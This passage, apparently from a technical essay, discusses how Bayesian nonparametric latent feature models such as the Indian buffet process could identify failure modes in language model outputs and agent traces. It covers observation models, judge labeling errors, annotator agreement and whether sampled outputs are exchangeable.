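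*Joint Modeling of Multiple Related Time Series via the Beta Process* (Fox, Sudderth and colleagues, 2011), an earlier version of the work, isolates the effect of the rows more cleanly. It uses three simulated series with known coefficients. Two long series switched between −0.8, −0.4 and 0.8, and a shorter one switched between −0.3 and 0.8. A rival model with the same autoregressive part, but with every behavior shared by all three series, typically described the short series with −0.4 instead of −0.3. The BP-AR-HMM distinguished these two coefficients better and improved the log-likelihood of new data by roughly 100. However, the short series had 500 time steps, which is a lot of evidence about one row.

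The 20% error on the real recordings seems to come mainly from the model rather than the search for a good fit. When the 2014 team started the fitting algorithm from the human labels, the algorithm deleted some exercises that occur in only one recording and relabeled side bends as twists. Restoring the deleted exercises lowered the probability of the result. The 2011 analysis also split knee raises and running into several behaviors, largely because the two people moved their upper bodies differently. Failure modes could split in the same way, for instance if invented citations look different in medical and legal answers.

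The 2014 team then analyzed 124 recordings with a median length of about 95 steps and found 33 behaviors. The examples they show look coherent, but nobody had labeled these recordings, so it is unclear whether 33 is the right number.

### Order between rows and order within them

The BP-AR-HMM, a model built for time series, treats recordings as exchangeable, so a lack of order among outputs does not by itself rule it out. The fitting algorithm relies on this exchangeability when it updates one recording's row, treating that recording as the last customer at the buffet. The time steps within a recording, however, are not exchangeable. If two behaviors each continue with probability 0.9, the order AAABBB is 6,561 times as probable as ABABAB, although both contain three of each.

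The IBP supplies only the rows, while the order within them comes from the Markov chain. A set of single outputs therefore does not violate the IBP prior merely because it lacks that order. Whether real outputs are exchangeable with one another is a separate question that needs its own tests.

The BP-AR-HMM assigns exactly one behavior to each time step, so single outputs can't be treated as sequences of length one. A recording can have both jogging and squatting in its row because the two happen at different times. An output with only one time step could express only one mode, whatever its row contained. The model would then partition the outputs, which the IBP was meant to avoid. Single outputs need an observation model in which several modes act on the same text at once.

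### How much evidence one row provides

A two-second stretch of jogging contains 20 time steps of 12 measurements each, or 240 numbers. That is a useful amount of data even though a behavior's rule of motion has 222 parameters when it uses one earlier step. The researchers also pool the stretches from all recordings that share a behavior, which improves the estimates further. By contrast, a short answer with an arithmetic slip may contain just one wrong number.

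The difference also affects how sure we can be that a particular output has a particular mode. Suppose that 10% of outputs have the mode, and that a judge flags it with probability 0.8 when it is present and 0.2 when it isn't. One flag raises the probability that the mode is present from 10% to 31%. In a time series where the mode, if present, lasts ten steps, flags on eight of those steps raise it to 99.8%, provided the judge's errors are independent from step to step. Asking the same judge ten times about one answer gives weaker evidence, because the judge is likely to repeat its mistakes.

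The loss is greatest for rare modes, especially those that appear in only one row. In motion capture, a behavior that occurs in a single recording can still be learned, and Fox and colleagues found several. In a table of short answers, we can't tell a mode that appears once from an accident. We have to identify a mode from its recurrence across outputs, so one with a frequency of 2% gives us about 20 examples in a collection of 1,000 failures.

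Long sequences don't ensure that a model finds every behavior. In a simulation with five series, the behavior that the 2011 model missed most often was one that appeared only briefly in a series. Length also doesn't help measure how common a mode is, because a hundred steps of jogging in one recording still count as one row. Ten thousand short answers can be much better for this than six long recordings.

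Another loss, which is harder to repair by collecting more outputs, is information about how often a judge flags each kind of output. If a judge flags half of all outputs for a format error, there could be two equally common kinds of output that it flags 100% and 0% of the time, or 80% and 20% of the time. More single flags would only confirm the overall rate of one half. If each kind persisted over consecutive steps, neighboring flags from the same kind would always agree in the first case and would agree 68% of the time in the second.

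Gassiat, Cleynen and Robin (2013), in *Finite state space non parametric Hidden Markov Models are in general identifiable*, proved that the joint distribution of three consecutive observations determines the switching probabilities and what each state produces, apart from the names of the states. The number of states must be known, the transition matrix must have full rank (with two states, this means that the next state depends on the current one), and no state's distribution of observations may be a linear combination of the others. The distributions can otherwise have any shape, and the observations can be discrete. *Minimax adaptive estimation of nonparametric hidden Markov models* (2015) notes that the distribution of a single observation is not enough, and *Frontiers to the learning of nonparametric hidden Markov models* (2023) adds that identification fails when the data are independent.

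An analyst may still be able to recover the modes from single outputs. The proof by Gassiat and colleagues works because the three observations are independent given the middle state. Three different measurements of the same output, such as a program's check of the format, a judge's label and the wording of the answer, could serve a similar purpose if their errors were independent given the modes. Stronger assumptions about what each mode looks like can also help. But an analyst with only one yes-or-no label per output and no such assumptions can't recover the modes, no matter how much data they collect.

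### Which language model data are sequential

The words in an answer have an order, but they aren't repeated measurements of a failure mode. In an expense report with a wrong total, nearly every word may match a correct answer. A format error is a property of the whole answer. Omission of a required element, the most common category in ErrorAtlas, has no location in the text.

Units longer than a token work better. In *A Statistical Physics of Language Model Reasoning*, Carson and Reisizadeh (2025) recorded the internal state of eight models after each sentence of their written reasoning. Changes between sentences were orders of magnitude larger than changes between tokens, which mostly reflected syntax. A statistical model that switches between four linear rules explained 68% of the variance in the next state, compared with 51% for a single rule. Even so, a single row is short, because the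 data contained about 9,800 sequences but only about 40,000 transitions, or roughly four per sequence.

Harrasse, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Fine-Tuning Induces Persistent Latent Policy States*, fitted a similar switching model and tested whether the order of the sentences mattered. In a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model trained for reasoning, a state lasted 8.0 sentences on average on grade-school mathematics problems. After the team shuffled the sentences, the average fell to 3.0, and the switching model predicted the next step worse than a single linear rule. This is good evidence of structure over time, but the states correspond to stages of reasoning more than to ways of failing. Some states were associated with wrong answers, and a method that avoided them by dropping unpromising beginnings beat a vote among several answers in 11 of 12 settings. The team doesn't claim that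 the same structure exists in agents that use tools.

Agent traces are the closest match to the exercise recordings. *TrajAudit* (2026) defines a trace as a series of steps, each consisting of a thought, a response, an action and an observation from the environment. An agent might start repeating a failed search at step 12 and stop at step 30, so the mode has a beginning and an end. Other modes, such as deleting the wrong file, take up a single step, and the later steps contain only the consequences.

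Some traces are also short. One set in the benchmark that *FALAT* (2026) uses has at most ten steps per trace, so three modes that took turns would get about three steps each. *FALAT* searches for the step that caused a failure, and it found the exact step in 46.0% of those traces and in 29.1% of a second, hand-crafted set. If researchers can't reliably tell when a failure began, a model of its duration will rely on noisy step labels.

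One can also make a time series from separate texts. *Characterizing Activity on the Deep and Dark Web* (Tavabi, Bartley and colleagues, 2019) applied the BP-HMM to 80 online forums with about 482,000 posts. The researchers described each post by its mix of 100 topics, averaged the posts in each forum by week, and found 28 states that the forums shared. One rare state picked out a burst of drug advertisements on a security forum. But quiet hacking forums, with about five posts a week, changed state more often than busy ones because their averages were more sensitive to individual posts. The researchers also acknowledge that averaging hides small events. In addition, each row represents a forum rather than a post. Averaging a chatbot's failures by week could show when a product's problems changed, but not which outputs share a mode.

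### What could replace the autoregressive part

The equation above multiplies the previous observation by a matrix, which makes no sense when the observation is "open file" or "run tests". *Automata from Agent Traces* (Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues, 2026) offers a starting point. It turned each message in twelve collections of traces into one symbol, such as the name of the tool the agent called, and needed only 6 to 42 symbols per collection. Knowing the previous symbol removed 51% to 68% of the uncertainty about the next one, measured as entropy.

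The simplest replacement is a BP-HMM with a table of symbol probabilities for each mode. With 30 symbols, that requires 29 free numbers per mode. However, within a mode, such a table treats "search, edit, search, edit" and "search, search, edit, edit" alike. A closer counterpart of the autoregressive part would give each mode its own probabilities for the next symbol given the previous one. This can capture a loop, but it takes 870 free numbers per mode, so estimates for rare modes would depend heavily on the prior. Dirichlet priors would suit both versions, because updating them only requires counting symbols or pairs of symbols. The 2014 fitting algorithm could also average over them exactly, as it requires.

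Symbols discard much of what matters, since a call to the right tool with the wrong file name gets the same symbol as a correct call. They also reflect the software around the agent. On tau2-bench, a set of customer-service tasks, Cho and colleagues built a single map of which steps follow which from the traces of four language models, and the map could replay every model's traces. A BP-HMM might therefore discover stages of work such as "editing" and "testing" instead of failure modes. The traces still contain information about failure, and in the best case, features based on the map ranked a failed run above a successful one 94% of the time. But the analysis would also need successful runs to separate failure modes from normal stages of work.

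*Tracing Agentic Failure from the Flow of Success* (2026) takes that approach. It represents each step by a vector from inside the language model, learns how these vectors change over successful runs, and flags the steps of failed runs that depart from the pattern. The original autoregressive equation could apply to these vectors because they are numerical, but each behavior would have 2,420 parameters even if the vectors were compressed to 40 dimensions, as in Carson and Reisizadeh's work. The method also requires access to the model's internals.

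All of these versions allow only one mode per step, but an agent can be stuck in a loop and misread its instructions at the same time. Fox and colleagues mention a related model, the infinite factorial hidden Markov model, which applies the IBP to a single sequence and lets each feature switch on and off according to its own Markov chain. Extending it to many runs would allow modes to overlap in time. For a run with only one step, each chain would reduce to a single yes or no, and together these values would form an ordinary row of the failure table.

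## Fitting the model to text and judge labels

We don't observe the failure table directly, so we use an observation model to infer the modes from an answer or a description of what is wrong with it. The choice of observation model also affects what a column of the table means.

### Words, embeddings and checklists

The simplest input is the words of the failed output. A topic model suits this input because it treats a document as a mixture of topics, and each topic as a set of words with probabilities. In one such model, the IBP compound Dirichlet process, the IBP selects the topics a document may use, and a Dirichlet draw then divides the document's words among them. In *Bayesian nonparametric comorbidity analysis of psychiatric disorders*, Ruiz, Valera and colleagues (2014) note that this model separates how common a topic is across documents from how prominent it is within one document.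 A rare topic can therefore account for most of the words in the few documents that use it.

A mode is then a set of words that tend to occur together. That could work for needless refusals, which often reuse the same phrases. But the strongest word patterns usually come from what the user asked about. The medical answer with the invented citation would probably be grouped under medicine, and a wrong total differs from the right one by only a few digits. Fitting the model to written descriptions of the failures would bring the topics closer to failure modes, but the descriptions would contain their writers' mistakes.

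An embedding turns the output into a list of numbers, which suits the linear-Gaussian model in Griffiths and Ghahramani's 2011 review:

xᵢ = zᵢA + noise

Here xᵢ is the embedding of output i, zᵢ is its row of the failure table, and each row of the matrix A is the vector for one mode. The model computes xᵢ by adding up the vectors for the output's modes and adding normally distributed noise. Each mode therefore shifts the embedding in a particular direction.

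Griffiths and Ghahramani tested this model on 100 photographs, each containing up to four everyday objects. The four most common columns matched the four objects perfectly, although three of them marked an object's absence instead of its presence. Three rarer columns captured slight differences in the objects' positions. With embeddings of model outputs, such extra columns could easily reflect an answer's length, language or subject.

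The third input is a judge's yes/no answers to a checklist of questions such as "Does the answer cite a source that does not exist?" A mode is then a set of answers that tend to occur together. One mode can affect the answers to several questions, and different modes can overlap in the questions they affect.

Fitting the model to the judge's separate answers about each category is better than fitting it to one summary label. Beesetty (2026), in *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, had a judge look for evidence of several error categories in incorrect solutions to mathematics problems. A program then tested the categories in a fixed order and used the first match as the label. Changing the order, while keeping the judge's answers the same, moved the share of failures labelled Compositional Collapse, the main category, from 26.4% to 76.4%.

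| Input | Suitable observation model | What a mode means | Main risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words | IBP compound Dirichlet process | Words that occur together | Modes follow the subject of the question |
| Embedding | Linear-Gaussian | A shift in the embedding | Modes follow length, language or subject |
| Checklist answers | Logit or noisy-OR | Answers that occur together | Modes follow the judge's errors |

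### Why Gaussian noise is wrong for yes/no answers

We could code "yes" as 1 and "no" as 0 and use the linear-Gaussian model anyway. Suppose the judge flags 10% of outputs that have no failure modes, and two modes each raise this rate by 60 percentage points. For an output with both modes, the linear model predicts 1.3, but a probability can't exceed 1. The model could correct the prediction by adding a column with a negative weight for outputs that have both modes, and that column would look like a third mode.

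The linear-Gaussian model also gets the size of the noise wrong, because it uses the same variance for every answer. An answer that is "yes" with probability p has a variance of p(1 − p), which is 0.25 when p is 50% and about 0.02 when p is 2%. If one explanation gives a "yes" a probability of 2% and another gives it 10%, a "yes" favors the second by 5 to 1. With Gaussian noise and a standard deviation of 0.5, it favors the second by only about 1.35 to 1. The model would therefore give too little weight to rare flags, which may be the only evidence of rare modes.

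### The multinomial-logit model

Ruiz and colleagues developed an IBP model for data in which each answer comes from a fixed set of options. They applied it to psychiatric diagnoses from a survey of 43,093 people and found that three hidden features described 20 disorders well. In a failure table, outputs take the place of people, and checklist questions take the place of diagnoses.

Let x_nd be the answer to question d for output n, and let R be the number of possible answers. The probability of answer r is

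P(x_nd = r) = exp(b₀ᵣ + Σₖ z_nk bₖᵣ) / Σₛ exp(b₀ₛ + Σₖ z_nk bₖₛ)

The sum over k runs over the modes, and z_nk is 1 if output n has mode k. The sum over s runs over all R answers and makes the probabilities add up to 1. The weight bₖᵣ measures how strongly mode k favors answer r, and b₀ᵣ is a bias term that applies to every output. Each question has its own weights and bias terms.

The table Z has an IBP prior with concentration α. Each weight and bias has a normal prior with mean zero and variance σ_B². The answers are independent given the table and the weights, so the probability of the data set is the product of the expression above over all outputs and questions.

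With two possible answers, only the difference between their weights matters. If the bias for "yes" is 3 lower than the bias for "no", the judge flags 4.7% of outputs with no modes. A mode that adds 4 to the "yes" side raises this to 73%, a mode that adds 2 raises it to 27%, and the two together raise it to 95%. The probability always stays between 0 and 1. Weights can also be negative, so a mode such as "refuses to answer" can make a flag for an invented citation less likely.

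Ruiz and colleagues describe the bias as a hidden feature that is always active. Without it, an output with no modes would have a zero in every exponent, and every answer would have probability 1/R. On a checklist of 20 yes/no questions, an output with nothing on the list wrong would then get ten flags on average under the model. The model could avoid this only by giving nearly every output an extra mode that pushes the answers toward "no", and an analyst might mistake it for a real failure mode.

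In the survey, the bias captures the diagnoses of people without any active feature. The team also set the rows of everyone without a diagnosis to zero in advance, which saved computation. An analyst studying failures could similarly have the judge answer the checklist for successful outputs too, and set those outputs' rows to zero. The bias would then largely measure how often the judge flags problems that aren't there.

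### The noisy-OR model

Wood, Griffiths and Ghahramani (2012), in *A Non-Parametric Bayesian Method for Inferring Hidden Causes*, a paper first presented in 2006, use a simpler rule for yes/no data. If a of the causes that can produce a sign are active, the sign appears with probability

1 − (1 − λ)ᵃ(1 − ε)

The parameter λ is the probability that one active cause produces the sign, and ε is the probability that the sign appears without any cause. For a checklist, ε is roughly the judge's false-positive rate. With λ = 0.8 and ε = 0.05, the probability of a flag is 5% with no relevant mode, 81% with one and 96% with two. Because modes can only make a flag more likely, this model is easier to interpret than the logit model but less flexible.

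The team tested the method on 50 stroke patients with 42 observed signs, such as weakness on the left side. The hidden causes were damaged brain areas. The model learned a low ε and a fairly high λ, and it correctly separated signs of damage in the two hemispheres. A neurologist judged the inferred areas "somewhat general" but not inappropriately mixed up.

Wood and colleagues put the IBP on the table that links signs to causes, so the signs are the buffet's customers. Each patient has each cause with the same fixed probability. To discover failure modes with different frequencies, we would need to put the IBP on the table that links outputs to modes instead, and separately learn how the modes link to the checklist questions.

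### Updating the table one entry at a time

There are too many possible tables to calculate the posterior probability of each. The standard alternative is a Gibbs sampler, which starts with some table and redraws one unknown at a time, given the current values of the others. After many passes, the tables it produces approximate a sample from the posterior.

The sampler first goes through the modes that at least one other output has. Because the outputs are exchangeable, we can treat the current one as the last customer at the buffet, so the prior probability of a 1 is m/N, where m is the number of other outputs with the mode. The sampler multiplies the prior probability of each value, 1 or 0, by the probability of the output's data given that value, then rescales the two products to sum to 1.

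Suppose 20 of the other outputs in a set of 100 have a failure mode, so the prior probability that the current output has it is 20/100, or 0.2. The judge flags the current output. A flag has probability 0.6 if the mode is present and 0.1 if it is absent. Multiplying the prior by these probabilities gives 0.2 × 0.6 = 0.12 for presence and 0.8 × 0.1 = 0.08 for absence, so the posterior probability of the mode is 0.12/0.20, or 0.6. The sampler then writes a 1 with probability 0.6 and a 0 otherwise, because always choosing the more likely value would hide the uncertainty. Without a flag, the products would be 0.08 and 0.72, and the posterior probability would be 0.1. If the mode affects several questions, the sampler multiplies the prior by the probability of each answer.

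In the second step, the sampler drops any modes that only the current output has and draws a new number of them. The prior for this number is Poisson(α/N). With α = 3 and 100 outputs, its mean is 0.03, so the prior probability of at least one new mode is about 3%. A new mode is then as likely as no new mode only if it makes the data about 33 times as probable. In practice, Wood and colleagues consider at most ten new columns at a time.

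The third step updates the weights. We can average over all possible weights exactly in the linear-Gaussian model but not in the logit model, so Ruiz and colleagues use the Laplace approximation. For each question, they find the most probable weights given the current table and replace the true distribution with a normal distribution with the same peak and curvature. The true distribution has only one peak, so the search can't stop at the wrong one. To save time, they group outputs that have the same modes and the same answer. Three modes and two possible answers give at most 16 groups, however many outputs there are.

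Other samplers draw the weights explicitly. Wood and colleagues propose small random changes to λ and ε and accept or reject each one according to how well it fits the data. They also draw α, whereas Ruiz and colleagues fixed it at 1 for their diagnoses. Learning α seems safer for failures because we don't know beforehand how many modes an output has.

Griffiths and Ghahramani acknowledge that the usual sampler is a heuristic when it includes data. The current table determines which entries the sampler updates, and this violates an assumption behind the proof that such samplers reach the correct distribution. They don't report how much difference this makes.

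### Variational inference and starting values

A Gibbs sampler can be slow on a large collection. Variational inference is an alternative that replaces the random draws with optimization. The analyst sets a maximum number of modes and approximates the posterior with a simpler distribution in which all the unknowns are independent. Each entry of the table has its own probability of being 1, and each weight has its own mean and variance. The algorithm adjusts these numbers to raise a lower bound on the log probability of the data until it stops improving.

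The independence makes the calculation fast, but it can make the results overconfident. Suppose an output's flags could come from mode A or mode B, but probably not both. The true posterior might give 50% to "A only" and 50% to "B only", which two independent probabilities can't reproduce. The algorithm will tend to choose one mode and give it a high probability.

The result also depends on where the algorithm starts. Ruiz and colleagues applied it to 52 yes/no criteria for personality disorders, with a limit of 25 features. They write that a random start would not have produced good solutions, so they ran six Gibbs samplers on parts of the data and started the algorithm from the 18 features the samplers found. After some cleaning, ten features remained. One mostly occurred with the most common feature and largely canceled its effect, so people with both looked like people with neither. They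 called this feature spurious and noted that the algorithm had been unable to remove it.

Gibbs samplers usually recover better from a bad start. When Ruiz and colleagues tested theirs on 200 simulated images made from four base images, it started with two features and at one point used eleven, some of which fit noise. It then dropped the extra features and returned the correct four. In simulations by Wood and colleagues, a Gibbs sampler reached similar numbers of causes whether it started from an empty table or a random one with ten columns. A rival method that added and deleted whole causes found too few when it started with one. With real failures, the right answer isn't known, so an analyst should run several samplers from different starting tables and check whether they agree.

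### Summarizing tables whose columns have no order

A sampler produces thousands of tables, and the failure mode in column 1 of one table may be in column 4 of another. Averaging the tables cell by cell would therefore mix up the modes. If the format error was in column 1 in half of the samples and the arithmetic slip was there in the other half, the average of column 1 would describe neither mode.

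Wood and colleagues avoid this with the matrix ZZᵀ, which counts the modes that each pair of outputs shares. In the first example, outputs 1 and 2 share one mode, and no other pair shares any. The diagonal gives the number of modes in each of the three outputs, which is 2, 1 and 1. None of these numbers depends on the order of the columns, so we can average them over all the samples. We can also estimate the probability that outputs 1 and 2 share at least one mode from the fraction of samples in which they do.

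These pairwise counts lose some information. Suppose three outputs all share one mode, and each also has a mode of its own, making four modes in total. Every output has two modes, and every pair shares one. The counts are the same if there are only three modes and each belongs to a different pair of outputs, so the analyst should report the number of modes separately.

To describe the individual modes, we need actual columns. We can use the most probable table among the samples, as Wood and colleagues did for the stroke patients, or match each sample's columns to those of a reference table and record how often each column reappears. Near-duplicate columns complicate both methods. *Correlated Non-Parametric Latent Feature Models* (2012) reports that repeated and "ghosted" features are common in models like the IBP, because several observations can propose similar features at once. The model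 still reconstructed the data well despite the repeated features, so a good fit does not guarantee that every column is a separate mode. The number of modes can be too high even when the labels are perfect, and errors by the judge make this worse.

### How judge errors become modes

Isolated errors do relatively little harm. If the judge wrongly flags 5% of outputs on each of three questions, and these errors are independent, about one output in 8,000 should get all three false flags. The bias term can account for the scattered flags without a new mode.

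Errors that occur together are much more dangerous. Suppose the judge misreads answers that contain tables, and wrongly flags all three questions on 20 of 1,000 outputs. With α = 1, the prior penalizes a new column with 20 ones by a factor of about 10⁴³. But if the column makes each of the 60 flags 95% probable instead of 5%, the fit improves by a factor of about 10⁷⁷. The model would almost certainly add the column, with high confidence. The column would capture a real pattern in the judge's answers, but not a failure mode of the language model.

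Beesetty found a real case that could produce such a column. Two of the mathematics problems involved puppies with spots, and the Bengali and Chinese translations left out the spots. Models that solved the translated problem correctly got 11%, while the reference answer was 89%. The judge flagged Compositional Collapse (noticing a required part of the problem and then dropping or misusing it) in 27 of 32 such answers. One group of native speakers found it in only 4 of them and a second, independent group in only 8, so the judge was mostly detecting the faulty translation.

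### How well judges and people agree in 2026

Studies usually measure agreement with Cohen's kappa (κ), which corrects for chance. It equals the observed agreement minus the agreement expected by chance, divided by 1 minus the agreement expected by chance. A value of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means agreement no better than chance. The correction matters for rare modes because two people who each mark a mode at random in 10% of outputs will still agree on 82% of outputs.

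In Beesetty's study, the judge model and the native speakers almost always agreed on whether an answer was correct (κ = 0.93). For the category Compositional Collapse, they agreed on 50.7% of 142 wrong answers, compared with 45.7% expected by chance (κ = 0.09). People could apply the category with some consistency, since the two groups of native speakers agreed with each other at κ = 0.66. When the same judge model received the instructions written for people, its agreement with the second group rose to κ = 0.64. Most of the problem was therefore in the prompt, which an analyst can fix.

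Failed agent runs are harder to read than short answers, but several teams report reasonable agreement between labelers. In *Repair or Resample?* (Luan, Yu and colleagues, 2026), three people labeled 536 failed runs of multi-agent systems with four categories that could overlap. In *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026), two people labeled 200 runs for 12 failure modes, and a calibrated judge then labeled 6,028. *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* (2026) compares the failure names that a person and a language model gave to cases from research papers and GitHub. *The Collaboration Tax* (2026) compares a judge with the majority vote of four experts, and *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026) compares three experts' labels on 50 runs.

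| Study | Labelers | κ |
|---|---|---|
| Luan and colleagues | Three people, by category | 0.37 to 0.72 |
| Shi and colleagues | Two people | 0.66 |
| Shi and colleagues | Judge and reference labels | 0.51 |
| *Why Agentic Workflows Fail* | Person and language model | 0.72 and 0.81 |
| *The Collaboration Tax* | Judge and majority of four experts, by failure stage | 0.51 to 0.73 |
| *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* | Three experts, last of five rounds | 0.85 |

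The highest value comes from experts who had already been through four rounds of comparison, so people new to the task would probably agree less. Averages also hide categories with low agreement. Shi and colleagues merged six categories into "Others" because κ was below 0.5 for each. In Luan and colleagues' data, annotators agreed least on repeated or stalled progress, where it is hard to decide when a reasonable retry becomes a loop. A fourth person reviewed the evidence and removed 16 labels for violated task constraints, even though all three annotators had agreed on them.

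Human labels are thus an imperfect standard, and a judge can sometimes match a person's labels about as often as another person does. *AlphaDiana* (Zhou, Li and colleagues, 2026) applied 17 overlapping error codes to 42 runs. Its automatic labels matched those of two people 88.0% of the time on average, and the two people matched each other 86.8% of the time.

Agreement between two judges is weaker evidence. *Historical Backtesting for Scientific Question Discovery* (2026), which studies the assessment of research questions rather than agent failures, found a κ of 0.60 between two frontier models on labels where people reached only 0.17. The agreement between models would have greatly overstated the labels' reliability.

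Programs can detect some failures that a judge reading the text can't. Liu, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Action-Space Shaping for LLM Agents*, used rules to assign each failed run one of seven failure modes, then asked three language models to label 150 of the runs. The models never chose two of the modes, because those depended on software flags that the team had removed from the records. For runs that the rules assigned to the other five modes and on which at least two models agreed, the rules matched the majority label 77% of the time. The logit model can include a program's check as another yes/no question alongside those the judge answers.

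### Building an error rate into the model

For each question, we need the probability s that the judge flags an output when the true answer is "yes" and the probability f that it flags one when the true answer is "no". We can't put κ directly into the observation model instead, because many combinations of false flags and missed failures can produce the same κ.

If we treat the first group of native speakers as correct, Beesetty's counts show that the original judge flagged 38 of the 52 answers with Compositional Collapse (73%) and 56 of the 90 without it (62%). In the earlier Gibbs update, a flag from this judge would raise the probability from 20% to only 23%. With the human instructions, the published figures imply rates of about 80% and 17%, measured against the second group, so a flag would raise the probability to about 55%. These rates are rough because the sample was chosen to include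 many flagged answers, but they show how much a better prompt can improve the data.

The observation model can then have two layers. Let t be the probability that the true answer is "yes", given the output's modes. The logit formula can supply t. The probability that the judge flags the output is

ts + (1 − t)f

If t is 0.9, s is 0.8 and f is 0.17, the judge flags the output with probability 0.737. If t falls to 0.02 and s and f stay the same, the probability is 0.183. Because the first layer describes the failures and the second describes the judge, the model no longer needs a mode to account for every false flag.

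To estimate s and f, people would check a random sample of outputs for each question. Suppose the judge wrongly flags 5 of 100 outputs whose true answer is "no". A flat prior then gives Beta(6, 96), which puts f roughly between 2% and 11%. The sampler can draw f from this distribution on every pass, so that the final table includes this uncertainty. Separate rates for each question matter because agreement varies so much between categories. The original noisy-OR model has one ε for all signs, so it would need one per question instead.

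The sampler can also estimate the rates without human checks, as Wood and colleagues did with ε and λ. But this usually requires several measurements with independent errors, so human checks are more direct.

Neither approach fully solves the problem of errors that occur together. The two-layer formula treats the judge's mistakes on different questions as independent, so 20 misread tables can still produce a false mode. Repeating the analysis with another judge may expose the false mode, but two judges may share the same weakness. On Compositional Collapse in Beesetty's data, a second frontier model agreed with the original judge (κ = 0.33) much more than with either group of people (0.09 or less). Before naming a column, somebody should read samples of the outputs that have it and of those that don't, along with the questions that produced them. Beesetty found the missing spots by examining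 the problems on which the judge and the native speakers disagreed most.

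## Are model outputs exchangeable?

The Gibbs sampler treats each output as the last customer at the buffet, which is valid only if the outputs are exchangeable. Exchangeability depends mostly on how the failures were collected. Failures from a random sample of user requests can be close to exchangeable, unlike those found by searching for more failures like the earlier ones.

### What exchangeability requires

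Exchangeable outputs don't have to be independent. Under a flat prior for the frequency of format errors, the probability that the first two failures both have one is 1/3, compared with 1/4 if each had an independent 50% chance. But the sequences "error, no error" and "no error, error" both have probability 1/6, so we learn nothing from the order of the outputs.

Exchangeability also requires that an output's origin not help predict its failure modes. Suppose rows 1 to 500 predate a software update that removed most format errors. A row's position then helps predict whether it has a 1 in the format-error column, so the rows are not exchangeable.

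By de Finetti's theorem, an exchangeable sequence that could continue forever behaves like independent draws from one hidden set of frequencies. Such draws are also always exchangeable, so in practice we can ask whether every row could be an independent draw from the same source.

Showing that model outputs are exchangeable would not establish the IBP's other assumptions. *Bayesian analysis of product feature allocation models* (2024) cites a 2018 result that exchangeable models are all mixtures of IBPs, or of the IBP's finite counterpart, the beta-Bernoulli model, if the probability of a table has a product form. Exchangeability does not imply the product form, which has to be assumed separately.

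Shuffling the rows doesn't solve the problem either. The shuffled rows are exchangeable in a narrow sense, because the analyst can no longer tell which prompt each output came from. But ten outputs from the same prompt still only show how the model responds to that prompt, and the next row from a new prompt doesn't continue the sequence in the way the theorem requires.

### One answer from each prompt

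The most defensible design draws prompts at random from a fixed population, such as one month of user requests, and samples one answer to each from a single version of the model. The answers that fail become the rows, which are independent draws from the same distribution even if the population contains many similar requests. If a fifth of the requests involve spreadsheets, about a fifth of the sampled prompts will too, and the frequencies of the failure modes will reflect that.

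The answers also need separate random seeds. A seed determines the random numbers used to choose each word. Ali (2026), in *Where Cross-Question Structure in LLM Errors Comes From*, tested whether a model's answers to different questions tend to be right or wrong together across repeated passes through a benchmark. There was no detectable pattern in 12 runs of 30 to 100 passes each, where every answer had its own seed. Strong patterns appeared when all questions in a pass shared a seed or a randomly chosen set of worked examples. With a shared seed, the same random numbers could make "B" a more likely answer to many questions at once.

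This result is encouraging for the simple design, but the models had at most 8 billion parameters, and the test would usually have missed a group of only nine related questions. The test also took each question's success rate as given, so it doesn't measure how similar several answers to the same question are.

Benchmarks are a less reliable source of prompts, because their makers often write several variants of the same idea. Llewellyn, Thornton and colleagues (2025), in *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks*, measured how strongly the prompts in 15 benchmarks or parts of benchmarks cluster in an embedding space. The values ranged from 0.61 to 0.90, on a scale where 0.5 means randomly scattered and 1 means strongly clustered. For four sets of attacks on two 2.8-billion-parameter language models, they then fitted a model that groups similar prompts. Treating every prompt as independent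 overstated the number of independent samples by a factor of 1.3 to 5.6.

The clustering scores alone are weak evidence against exchangeability, since independent draws from a population with distinct topics would also form clusters. The second result is more relevant, because the attack prompts were built around a few known weaknesses. But the correction also changes the quantity being estimated, because it gives every cluster equal weight regardless of how many prompts it contains. For one model and one type of attack, the estimated success rate fell from 31% to about 26%. Whether the new estimate is better depends on whether users would send prompts in the benchmark's proportions.

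### Several answers from the same prompt

Researchers often sample each prompt several times. Suppose they collect ten failed answers to each of 100 prompts, giving 1,000 rows, and a failure mode appears in ten of those rows. The IBP's posterior for the mode's frequency is Beta(10, 991), with a mean of 1.0% and a standard deviation of 0.3 percentage points.

If all ten answers came from one prompt, that standard deviation is much too small. Perhaps the prompt contains a misleading date that causes the failure in every answer. We have then seen the failure mode in one prompt out of 100, and the posterior is Beta(1, 100). Its mean is also about 1.0%, but its standard deviation is 0.010, and the 95% interval widens from roughly 0.5%–1.7% to 0.03%–3.6%.

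The same ten 1s can provide very different amounts of evidence, depending on how they are spread over the prompts. To account for this, we can calculate the mode's share within each prompt and divide the standard deviation of the 100 shares by the square root of 100, which gives the standard error of the mean share.

| Where the ten 1s occur | Standard deviation of the frequency | Equivalent number of independent outputs |
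|---|---|---|
| Ten prompts, one answer each | 0.003 | 1,100 |
| Five prompts, two answers each | 0.004 | 520 |
| Two prompts, five answers each | 0.007 | 200 |
| One prompt, all ten answers | 0.010 | 100 |

(The first row slightly exceeds 1,000 because the 1s are spread more evenly than by chance.) The IBP uses only the column total, so it gives the same answer in all four cases.

Survey statisticians measure this loss with the design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of answers per prompt and ρ is the correlation between answers to the same prompt. Dividing the number of outputs by the design effect gives the effective sample size. With ten answers per prompt and ρ = 1, the design effect is 10, so 1,000 outputs have an effective sample size of 100. Kaur (2026) points out in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* that even a correlation of 0.1 gives a design effect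 of 1.9, which nearly halves the effective sample size.

We don't have a general estimate of ρ for failure modes, and it probably varies a lot between them. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* reports a related measurement, in which judges rated each item ten times. The correlation between ratings of the same item was between 0.50 and 0.93, so ten ratings were equivalent to between 1.07 and 1.81 independent ones. Answers to a prompt vary more than ratings of a fixed text, so their correlation may well be lower.

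Published results often leave out the information needed for this correction. Kaur discusses the model card for Anthropic's Claude 2, which reports harmful responses to four of 328 prompts. The developers sampled five responses per prompt, but the card does not give how many of the 1,640 responses were harmful. It mentions that one of the four prompts caused trouble in about half of its samples. Readers can therefore estimate how many prompts can lead to a harmful response, but not how many responses are harmful.

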